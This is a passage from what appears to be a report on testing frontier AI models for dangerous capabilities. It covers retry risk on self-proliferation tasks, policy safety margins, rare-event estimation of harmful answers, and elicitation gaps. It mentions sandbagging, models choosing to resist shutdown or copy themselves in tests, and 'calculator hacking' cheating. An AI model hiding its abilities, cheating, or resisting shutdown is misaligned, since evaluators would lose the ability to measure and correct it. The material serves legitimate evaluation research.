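The milestone estimate covers one attempt at a task. If the agent can try again, the risk grows with the number of attempts, at a rate that depends on how much progress each failure erases. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, worked out the consequences for a test in which the agent fails every attempt, which they call a clean sheet.

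Suppose a task has k steps and an agent makes B attempts, each at a single step and with probability p of success. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it must succeed k times in a row. Such a run could begin at roughly B points and has probability pᵏ at each, so the risk that the agent completes the task is about B pᵏ. If the agent keeps every step it has completed, it only needs k successes anywhere among the B attempts. There are about Bᵏ/k! ways to place them, so the risk is about (Bp)ᵏ/k!. Both formulas hold when successes are rare, and the second also requires Bp to be well below 1.

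An intruder whom defenders lock out after any mistake is close to the first case. An agent setting up its own servers is closer to the second, because the server it rented an hour ago is still there when the next step goes wrong. A task can also have checkpoints that save progress at some steps but not others. For a task of four steps with a 1% success rate at each, the chance of finishing is roughly:

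| What a failure erases | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All progress | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Progress since a checkpoint after step two | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Only the attempt itself | 1 in 54 | 1 in 7 |

Doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk in the top row and multiplies it by about eight in the bottom row. (With fewer attempts or a lower success rate, the factor would approach sixteen.)

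The amount of testing needed depends just as much on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Suppose a company wants 97.5% confidence that an agent given a million attempts has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of finishing a four-step task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that this takes about 1,200 test attempts with no successes if a failure erases the agent's progress, and about 16 million if it doesn't.

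Checkpoints also affect which steps are worth testing. If the agent's progress is saved after the third of four steps, it has to complete the first three in a row but can then keep retrying the last one. Given enough attempts, it will almost certainly succeed, so failures there are weak evidence of the overall risk. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues proved that, when successes are rare and attempts are many, any test plan that needs close to the minimum number of runs must divide nearly all of them equally among the first three steps.

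### What forty failures cover

Phuong and colleagues tested Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra on self-proliferation tasks, which concern whether a model could acquire resources and keep itself running. One task, "Implement paper", had four milestones, and each model failed all ten of its unaided runs at every milestone. Multiplying the four observed success rates, all zero, would have given a risk of zero, so they used a Bayesian calculation that started with every success rate equally likely. They reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of success in a single complete trial, and made no claim about repeated attempts.

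Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts a company could allow, given the same forty failures, if it accepted at most a 1% chance that the agent finishes the task. If the success rate p is the same at every step, forty failures give it a 97.5% upper confidence bound of about 8.8%. The rates could also differ between steps, which would lower the chance of four successes in a row.

At a success rate of p = 8.8% per step, the chance of four successes in a row is about 1 in 16,600. If every failure erases all progress, a run of four successes within B attempts has at most B − 3 possible starting points, so the risk is at most (B − 3)p⁴. That stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted calculation of the exact risk, covering every combination of rates compatible with the record, extended the limit to 185. The simple formula is probably too cautious because it counts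 runs starting at any attempt, although a successful run can start only at the first attempt or just after a failure.

If the agent keeps its progress, the same record covers only 10 attempts, a quarter of the number the testers made, on a task that takes at least four attempts. Using the larger figure would require showing that real failures send the agent back to the beginning. The forty test runs provide no evidence about whether they do, because each run began from a state the testers had prepared.

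### Prepared starting points and shared causes

The most important assumption is that an agent is never more likely to complete a step in real use, whatever has happened before, than from the test's prepared starting point. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the test does not check it. For example, a tester might start the agent in a tidy folder containing a human's solution to the earlier steps. An agent that had written its own solution might know better how to continue, and its real success rate would then be higher than the measured one. If the agent's own work was full of hidden mistakes, its real success rate could instead be lower.

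It isn't enough for the assumption to hold on average. In a two-step task, for example, a trick known to 5% of users might make the agent succeed at every attempt, while everyone else always fails. Testing either step with randomly chosen users would find a success rate of 5%, and multiplying the two rates would give 0.25%. But 5% of users would complete the whole task, because anyone who gets through the first step is certain to get through the second. If a common cause like this could link the four steps of "Implement paper", the forty failures would show only that the chance of completing one run is below about 9%, the same bound that forty failures at the whole task would have given.

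The analysis also assumes that the agent can't skip a step or reach the goal by another route, though Højmark's models often did so. It excludes agents that improve from one attempt to the next, for example by reading their own error messages, unless the measured rates already allow for the improvement. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues present the limits of 185 and 10 as conditional calculations, not as findings about Gemini.

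A tester could check some of this with fairly little effort. Full runs on an easier version of the task, one the agent sometimes completes, would show whether the milestone estimate is too low. Starting some runs from the agent's own earlier work instead of a human's solution would show whether the starting point matters. Neither check would prove that the same results hold for the dangerous version.

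### Testing at intervals, with a margin

A clean test result becomes outdated when a company trains a stronger model, even if every assumption about the old model was right. Companies can't run a full set of tests after every small change, so they test at intervals and try to keep a safety margin large enough to cover any capabilities the model gains between tests.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy, since replaced, required a full assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic improvements, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation. The company used calendar time for the second criterion because it could not measure how much fine-tuning and elicitation added. The assessment had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold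 unless widely available methods of enhancing finished models made surprising advances.

Anthropic also built in a margin by using an easier task. It considered both of its thresholds for automated AI research ruled out if a model could not carry out a wide range of software tasks that would take a person two to eight hours. A model that failed at those tasks was a long way from replacing a researcher, so the company would have time to prepare once models began to succeed at them.

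The current policy relies less on fixed triggers. Besides its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model. For an internal model, it promises the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

The faster progress is, the more of the safety margin is used up between assessments. Anthropic illustrates a doubled rate of progress with a baseline year in which effective compute grows ninefold, which would become 81-fold at double the rate. If growth is steady, effective compute would grow threefold in six months at the baseline rate and ninefold at double the rate. The sixfold buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy would therefore have covered six months of growth at the baseline rate but not at double the rate. The fourfold trigger would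 have required a new assessment about every seven and a half months at the baseline rate and about every four months at double the rate.

Companies have not always measured their margins. Anthropic admitted two lapses in a review of its policy's first year, which is quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks company policies. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The delay hardly matters, but the second lapse is more serious because a model that passes a test at the threshold itself may be just below that threshold.

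The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* ties the margin to the next test. The company sets an "alert threshold" for each Critical Capability Level, meant to warn it if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up and the "safety buffer" no longer looks adequate, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold. It may also update the threshold if a model reaches it but the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risks are acceptable. That makes sense when the first threshold was set too low. It also lets the company widen or narrow its margin after seeing a result, so outsiders would need to know the old threshold and the reason for the change.

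### A model of late detection

A margin helps only if the tests detect that an AI system has entered it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how late detection might come. They place danger on a single scale and describe a set of tests by its sensitivity r(y), the rate at which it detects abilities around danger level y. They assume that the tests never give false alarms and that the company's estimate is the highest level at which it has found anything. If the threshold is at y* and the AI system has reached level y, the chance that the tests have not yet revealed the crossing is exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y. With a constant sensitivity r, this is exp(−r(y − y*)). Detection therefore becomes likely only once the system is some way past the threshold, and how far depends on the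 tests' sensitivity just above the threshold.

In their main example, danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and AI systems gain one unit per time step. The weaker of two test suites misses the crossing entirely in just under 10% of cases, and otherwise detects it 1.5 steps late on average. The stronger suite, which is four times as sensitive, detects it half a step late. In a variant where both suites have few hard tests, their sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6. The stronger suite then misses the crossing only about 10% of the time, but the weaker one misses it 40% of the time. If the threshold were in the region with few tests, both suites would miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

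A company that puts all its effort into hard tests above the threshold gets little warning that its models are approaching that threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers. A company that starts testing late has less time to build tests and fewer past results to show how fast danger is rising, so it is less likely to build them at the right level. If competition leads developers to make fewer, larger jumps between the models they test, the true level of danger can pass a threshold between one test and the next.

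These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real test program. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, and concluded that a sensitivity was hard to infer from them. Real dangers don't fall on one scale, and a score on a set of tasks isn't a detection rate. Under the exponential formula, each further level of danger also gives the tests a new chance of detection. But if a model is hiding its abilities, or the testers have set up a tool wrongly, every test could fail for the same reason, and the chance of a miss would no longer shrink as the model becomes more dangerous.

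The model is most useful for comparing plans. For example, a company that knows its hardest tests are weak can use the model to see that a wider margin below the threshold won't fix them. It would need better tests just above the threshold or a lower threshold that its existing tests can cover.

### Forecasting the next model

To choose a margin, a company has to forecast how much its next model will improve. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) expressed the hope that researchers might discover scaling laws for dangerous capabilities. Developers could then predict these capabilities from a model's training data, algorithm and computing power, and avoid training a model that would have them.

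Forecasts made in 2026 suggest that even ordinary software skills are hard to predict a year ahead. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. In early 2026 the longest time horizon it had measured on software tasks was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post by a METR researcher, time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. If that trend continued, the longest would be somewhat below 20 hours at the end of 2026. The researcher's median guess was 24 hours, because recent growth might have been faster than the long-run trend. About a month later, the researcher already considered these forecasts much too conservative.

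Five hours is also in the middle of the two-to-eight-hour range that Anthropic's May 2025 policy used as an early checkpoint. This does not prove that the model had passed the checkpoint, because succeeding half the time on METR's tasks is not the same as handling a wide range of such work. But it shows how quickly a seemingly comfortable margin can shrink.

A forecaster at Redwood Research made a similar correction in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. The forecaster had expected progress in 2026 to be a little slower than in 2025 but now expected it to be considerably faster, partly because of a planned increase in training compute. Better scaffolding, the software that prompts a model and connects it to tools, also seemed able to get much more out of models on very large tasks. The forecaster also thought the time horizon was much shorter at 90% reliability than at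 50%, so the size of the margin depends on how reliable a dangerous model would need to be as well.

Two people revising their forecasts upward is weak evidence, and both were writing about software, where success is unusually easy to check. Some prominent forecasts from 2025 were too high. No one has shown that forecasts of dangerous biological or cyber capabilities from one model to the next are accurate enough to determine how wide a margin should be.

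A margin can be useful without an exact forecast. It covers small improvements and new prompting methods that arrive after a test, and it gives the company time to build safeguards before it needs them. A company that waits until a model tests at the threshold has to build them when it already has a dangerous model. The main downside of too wide a margin is that safeguards come earlier than necessary, which is easier to correct than failing to notice that a model has crossed the threshold.

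The objection is that capabilities may jump further than any margin a company would accept. Long tasks make such jumps more likely, because small gains at each step multiply. If a task has 20 necessary steps, an agent that gets each one right 80% of the time completes the task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 36% of the time. Højmark and colleagues give this as a reason why new capabilities can seem to appear suddenly.

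The same multiplication quickly weakens the evidence from a clean test. In the record of forty Gemini failures, the simple formula covered 169 attempts if every failure erased all progress. If a successor were twice as likely to succeed at each step, the highest per-step success rate compatible with that record would double to 17.6%, and the chance of four successes in a row would rise sixteenfold. The formula would then cover only 13 attempts. A company that measured only completion of the whole task would probably see no successes from either model.

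Milestone results may be more useful for tracking progress than for estimating risk. An agent's success rate at single steps can rise through several models while its success rate on the whole task stays close to zero. Højmark found that the method underestimates success, but this matters less for tracking progress if the error stays about the same from one model to the next. However, a new model that finds a shortcut past the milestones would break the trend without warning.

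A company can also reduce the growth between tests by training more slowly. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer, and that companies should improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Six extra weeks allow more preparation, but if the training run is just as large, the jump from the last tested model to the next may be as large as before.

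## Estimating behaviours too rare to appear in a test

A prompt that produced no harmful answer in a test might have produced one on the hundredth try, and some prompts come much closer to doing so than others. Since 2024, researchers have used these differences between prompts to estimate rates far below those that plain sampling can detect in a test of ordinary size. Wu and Hilton (2024) formalised the problem for language models, as Parulekar and Liu recount in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). Wu and Hilton asked how often random inputs would lead a model to choose one particular token (a word or part of a word) next. Later work turned to whole answers, particularly harmful ones.

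### From yes or no to an elicitation probability

If a tester samples 10,000 answers to the same prompt and three are harmful, the prompt's estimated elicitation probability, meaning the chance that any one answer is harmful, is 3 in 10,000. A tester who sampled only one answer would almost certainly have missed the harmful behaviour.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on the 313 StrongREJECT prompts without adding any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, always produced the most likely next token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the prompts. Over 10,000 sampled answers per prompt, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of the prompts. For Olmo-3-7B, which had the lowest rates of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

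The prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities often account for most of the risk. Suppose 999 prompts each have an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and one prompt has a probability of 1 in 100. If users send every prompt once, that one prompt accounts for about 91% of the expected harmful answers. A user who finds it and sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting a harmful answer. A company planning a large release therefore needs to know the highest elicitation probabilities, but a small test will usually not include the prompts that have them.

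### Extrapolating from the ten worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate the worst elicitation probability among many more prompts than the tester has tried. The tester first measures the elicitation probability p of each prompt in a test set, say 1,000 prompts, and converts it into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

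The logarithms are natural. The score rises with p, and every possible score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so extending a trend in the scores always gives a valid probability.

The tester then takes the ten highest scores. In a set of 1,000 prompts, these run from the top 1% to the top 0.1%. The tester plots each score against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, fits a straight line by least squares, and extends the line to rarer prompts.

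Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises.

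Suppose the top 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.0001 and the top 0.1% have at least 0.001. A line through these two points gives:

| Share of prompts | −log p | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (measured) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| Top 0.1% (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| Top 0.01% (forecast) | 5.18 | −1.64 | 0.006 |
| Top 0.001% (forecast) | 3.89 | −1.36 | 0.02 |

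Each tenfold step towards rarer prompts adds 0.29 to the score, which multiplies −log p by 0.75. The forecast probability for the worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore about 0.02. A simpler extrapolation, in which the probability keeps growing tenfold at each step, would give 0.1 for the same prompt and an impossible probability of 10 two steps later.

An attacker who found the prompt with a 0.02 success rate and sent it 100 times would have about an 87% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The risk is also substantial when each prompt is sent only once. On the same fitted line, the thousand worst prompts out of 100,000 would together have roughly a 40% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that the combined risk could be high even when no single prompt worked often.

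The forecast is sensitive to the few prompts it uses. If the top 0.1% in the example had reached 0.002 instead of 0.001, the two-point forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts would have been about 0.06, three times as high. Using ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

The method also requires that scores on ordinary prompts help predict scores on the worst ones. For the earlier model with one perfect phrasing in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts will probably produce only zeros, so the tester will have no nonzero scores to fit a line to.

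### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training to write prompts asking for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each of the 19. They used test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each, meaning the model before its training as an assistant.

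The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. That share rose to 86% when the test set had 900 prompts and the forecast covered 90,000. The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. Many of the misses involved very small probabilities, and the average absolute error was always below 0.02.

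The direction of the error also matters, because underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. The forecasts, which fitted a line to the top ten scores, still underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, though a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time.

In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the chance that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the harmful information. This takes less computation than sampling answers repeatedly, because a model assigns a probability to every token it might write, but it misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment closer to real use, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a telling keyword. The forecasts in this experiment were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on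 average, and 75% of them correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

These results apply only to attackers who do not adapt. The test prompts and the forecast prompts came from the same pool, which a model wrote from fixed instructions. People who learn from each failed attempt will move to prompts outside that pool. The forecasts also covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test set. Jones and colleagues think the line could extend to billions of prompts, but they had no practical way to check.

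### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Forecasting from elicitation probabilities requires measuring them, and it takes tens of thousands of ordinary answers to measure a probability of 1 in 10,000 well. The tester can reduce that number with importance sampling, which means sampling from an altered model that misbehaves more often and then correcting the estimate for the alteration.

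The correction weights each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing that exact answer divided by the altered model's probability. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of answers, including harmless ones. Suppose the altered model answers harmfully half the time and is 5,000 times as likely as the original to write each of those harmful answers. In 500 answers, about 250 will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000. The estimate is then 250 × (1/5,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would have only about a 5% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

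Angell and colleagues altered their models by steering: they recorded a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, took the difference between the two averages, and added it to the model's activity while it wrote. Too much steering produces answers that the original model would practically never write, and these contribute almost nothing to the estimate. They therefore blended the steered model with the original and switched back to the original partway through each answer, using a tenth of the prompts to choose the settings.

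Across five open models, the method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, though, 10,000 ordinary answers contain only one harmful answer on average, so the comparison figures were rough. The comparison also excluded prompts whose 10,000 ordinary answers included no harmful ones, so it couldn't test the estimates for the rarest behaviour.

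Because these estimates took less compute, it was also possible to study how wording affects the rate of harmful answers. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the prompts 25 times each without trying to make them more effective. For one question about belittling someone because of their gender, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer went from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. A very low rate for one wording, even if measured precisely, is therefore poor evidence about the rate for another.

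They also used the estimates for some rewritten prompts to predict the worst case among the rest, and the predictions were good. But they split the rewrites at random, so versions of the same question could end up in both groups. Predicting the results for new questions would be harder.

### When the altered model misses a way to fail

Importance sampling is correct on average if the altered model can produce every harmful answer the original can, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose the original model can reach a harmful result by two routes, with chances of 1 in a million for the first and 9 in a million for the second. If the altered model takes the first route half the time and the second once in 10 million answers, a sample of 500 will almost certainly contain only the first. The weights will look consistent, and the estimate will be about 1 in a million, a tenth of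 the true rate.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, designed a method to address this problem. They train the altered model to make the event more likely, and penalise it for moving too far from the original. The strength of the penalty depends on how uneven the weights are during training. This makes the altered model less likely to concentrate on a few easy routes. However, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the weights of the answers they have seen whether they have missed others.

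The method needs only a signal that tends to increase as the rare event becomes more likely, not examples of the event itself. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the signal could be the probability of issuing a delete command. Many deletion attempts would fail for lack of permission, but they would bring the model closer to the event.

Yang and colleagues checked the method on 319 events with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. Most were simple, such as a given token appearing somewhere in up to 50 tokens of text, because the true probability of such an event can be calculated accurately. On GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, 128 answers put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true value, on average, for events rarer than 1 in 10 million. For events between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method used less than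 1/800 of the computing power that plain sampling would have needed, even counting the computing power used to train the altered model.

The method reduced computing power much less for more complicated events. When three given tokens had to appear in any order, it used about one-eleventh as much computing power as plain sampling for the rarest event, which had a chance of about 1 in 270,000. For the most common event, which had a chance of about 1 in 150, it used more than 100 times as much as plain sampling because of the computing power needed to train the altered model.

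### Reaching a rare event in stages

Multilevel splitting divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. The tester needs a score that measures how close each attempt came to the event. Out of 1,000 attempts, the tester keeps the 100 with the highest scores and makes small variations on them to get back to 1,000, rejecting any that score below the lowest of the 100. Repeating this raises that cutoff and moves the whole group towards the event. If a tenth of the attempts pass each of five cutoffs, and a tenth of the last group reach the event, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or 1 in a million. This takes about 6,000 attempts, while plain sampling would need about a million for the event to occur once on average.

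*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to commercial models through their ordinary interfaces, without access to the weights or internal activity. It scored answers by length and estimated how often a model would produce at least 20,000 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, a tenth of the answers passed at each of three successive levels, and about a third of the last group reached 20,000 tokens. Multiplying these fractions gives an estimate of 1 in 3,000, from 3,700 attempts. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting, the estimate was about 1 in 76, from 1,900 attempts.

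These rates apply to artificial prompts. Eshra and colleagues generated random numbers and turned them into strings of 40 tokens using the vocabulary of a small open model. Changing the small model sometimes changed the estimate by a factor of up to 100. They therefore use their figures to compare models on the same prompts, not to estimate how often people will see the behaviour. Length is also an unusually convenient score, since a 5,000-token answer is closer to the limit than a 500-token one. A refusal to help with a weapon usually does not show how close the model came to helping.

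A related method splits answers while the model is still writing them. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers to one prompt and pause them at intervals. They group the unfinished answers, copy some from the rare groups and drop some from the crowded ones. Each answer has a weight, which they adjust so that each group's total weight stays the same. The original model writes every token, so the tester doesn't have to build an altered model. The estimate is correct on average however the tester forms the groups, but bad grouping makes it erratic. When Liu and colleagues grouped the answers at random in one experiment, 91% of the runs returned an estimate of zero.

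Grouping works best when unfinished answers in the same group have similar chances of ending badly. Liu and colleagues grouped answers by the model's internal activity in the early stages and by a harmfulness score later. With this grouping, on one story prompt with a true rate of about 1 in 80,000, the average over 40 runs was within 5% of the true rate, compared with 35% for the steering method from Angell and colleagues. Individual runs still varied by more than the rate they were estimating. The best version needed about half as many samples as plain sampling for the same accuracy.

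A tester can also reuse the splitting method's answers if the definition of harm changes, which may be its bigger advantage. In another story experiment, Liu and colleagues lowered the harmfulness threshold without generating new answers. At the lowest threshold, the steering method's estimate was less than half the true rate, because its model had been altered to target the old definition. Three of the four versions of the splitting method stayed within about 2% of the true rate.

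An estimator that returns zero is particularly misleading in safety work. Parulekar and Liu compared several estimators on Wu and Hilton's original task, using models of one, two and four layers. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none for the rarest outputs and returned zero. A method that recombined parts of the model's internal activity avoided zeros but usually gave estimates that were too high. Parulekar and Liu's own splitting method was less biased overall but sometimes gave estimates that were far too low. The best choice depended on how heavily they penalised underestimates. A company screening for catastrophic risks would have reason to prefer the method that usually overestimated.

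### Where to spend repeated samples

Testers with a fixed budget have to decide which prompts to test more. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) sampled five answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, to each of 5,694 AIRBench safety prompts. The model answered 4,923 of them safely all five times, but 790 of those produced at least one unsafe answer in a new round of 150 answers per prompt. The overall share of unsafe answers was nearly the same in both rounds (7.50% and 7.54%), so the average did not show how many prompts could fail.

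They then trained a simple predictor on the first five answers, using the wording and meaning of the prompts, and ranked the clean prompts by predicted risk. The top tenth contained 25% of the hidden failures for Qwen, two and a half times as many as a random tenth, and 19% for Google's Gemma 3n E4B. Qwen was more likely to fail on prompts that resembled known failures, and ranking by that resemblance alone did almost as well as the full predictor.

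Jones and colleagues suggest a similar way to reduce sampling for their forecasts. The fit uses only the ten highest scores, so a tester can stop sampling a prompt once its score clearly won't be among them.

The main danger of concentrating on doubtful prompts is that the tester finds more of the failures already known and neglects unfamiliar ones. Spending part of the budget on randomly chosen prompts would guard against that. Repeated sampling also makes grading errors matter more. If a grader wrongly flags 1 safe answer in 1,000, about 14% of prompts that always get safe answers will appear to fail at least once in 150 answers. Broadwater and Broadwater's automated grader agreed with a human on 80% of the 200 answers they compared. Some of the hidden failures may therefore be grading mistakes, and a person should read the flagged answers before a company treats them as real failures.

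### Where the prompts come from

All these methods depend on an assumed set of prompts. Some estimate how a model responds to one fixed prompt, and others extrapolate to more prompts of the same kind. They can extend a test's results from 1,000 prompts to 100,000, or from harmful answers that occur 1 time in 100 to ones that occur 1 time in 10,000, but they don't show whether people will send prompts like those in the test.

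To test how a model will behave with ordinary users, a company can take prompts from its own records. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. The share of bad replies is a forecast of the rate after release. The study covered four releases and about 1.3 million conversations.

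Most of the forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rates OpenAI later measured. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as with the previous model. They did better when rates changed by at least half, beating that assumption in 8 of 11 categories. The worst forecast was for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking", which occurred in 35 of every 100,000 replies, 21 times the predicted rate.

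OpenAI expected to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred in at least about 3 in 100,000 replies. To measure lower rates, a tester could take prompts from real conversations and use importance sampling or splitting on each. The prompts would be realistic, but they would provide little evidence about attackers, because past records contain few skilled attempts to build a weapon and a new model may attract people who had no use for the old one. None of these estimates is a guaranteed upper bound, since each relies on a fitted trend, a well-chosen altered model or a useful score.

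### From harmful answers to long agent tasks

Most of the experiments concern answers that a model could give but usually withholds. Steering the model towards compliance makes these answers more common because it already has the knowledge. But steering won't give a model the skill to break into a hardened network, and if the model never succeeds, the tester has no successes to reweight. These methods are therefore better suited to testing refusals and bad intentions than to showing that a model lacks an ability.

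The evidence on dangerous actions is limited. Jones and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose to seek power, resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere under up to 100,000 sets of instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice under any one set were accurate, with an average error of about 15%. But the model only chose between two written options, and the researchers caution that such choices might not reflect its behaviour in more open-ended situations.

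Importance sampling is harder to use on long tasks because an answer's weight is a product over all its tokens, so small differences between the altered model and the original compound. If the altered model is 1% more likely than the original to choose each of 1,000 tokens in a row, the answer's weight is about 1/21,000, compared with 1 if the two models matched. The correction remains valid, but a few answers with extreme weights can determine the estimate. Yang and colleagues developed their method with agents in mind, and it still worked as outputs grew from 10 to 50 tokens, but an agent working for hours may write many thousands.

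An agent's next step also depends on what its tools return, and a tester replaying an old conversation may not be able to recreate the same files or web pages. Williams and colleagues found that differences between the simulated and real environments caused most of their largest errors. Without those differences, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. For conversations with many turns, Angell and colleagues propose adding a simulated user, but the tester would then have to check that model's accuracy too.

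Splitting may be the most promising approach for long tasks. A tester could pause an agent inside a virtual machine, copy the whole machine and let each copy continue separately. Each copy would start from a state the agent had reached itself, which avoids the milestone method's problem with prepared starting points. The tester would still need a way to measure progress along unexpected routes, and enough runs that succeed at the early stages to copy from. Liu and colleagues have tested their version only on single written answers.

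## Experiments on abilities that tests fail to reveal

When a model fails every attempt at a task, the methods described so far have only scores of zero to work with. If the model does have the ability, either the testers did not draw it out or the model held back (sandbagging). More effort by the testers usually helps in the first case but may not in the second, because a sandbagging model can keep failing however many tools and attempts it gets. Researchers have studied the two problems with different kinds of experiment.

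### What a larger budget adds

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a tester records and the score the same model could reach with the best possible elicitation. Testers can't measure the whole gap because nobody knows what the best elicitation is, but they can measure parts of it by changing one condition and rerunning the test.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, did this for computing power. Most work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and let each run use far more tokens than most tests allow. When a run became too long for the model to handle, software replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, the system reported whether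 each answer was correct. In the other half, it confirmed only that it had saved the answer.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Points gained from the larger budget | Points gained from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (research-level math) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
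| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

Extra submissions use up tokens, so the two gains overlap and can't be added together. Both gains are also averages over models that differed a lot, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems.

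Software tasks gained little from a larger budget because their usual budgets were already large. When AISI started from 1 million tokens instead, a tenfold increase raised performance on the same two software benchmarks by about 25%. METR also tested a larger budget in February 2026, when it measured Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The results had not clearly levelled off, so METR quadrupled the budget to 32 million tokens, but the time horizon barely changed.

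On AISI's 71 short hacking exercises, by contrast, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only with more than 10 million tokens. AISI also tested models on two simulated networks, one of which takes 32 steps to break into completely. Increasing the tokens from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular skill from the operator. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps.

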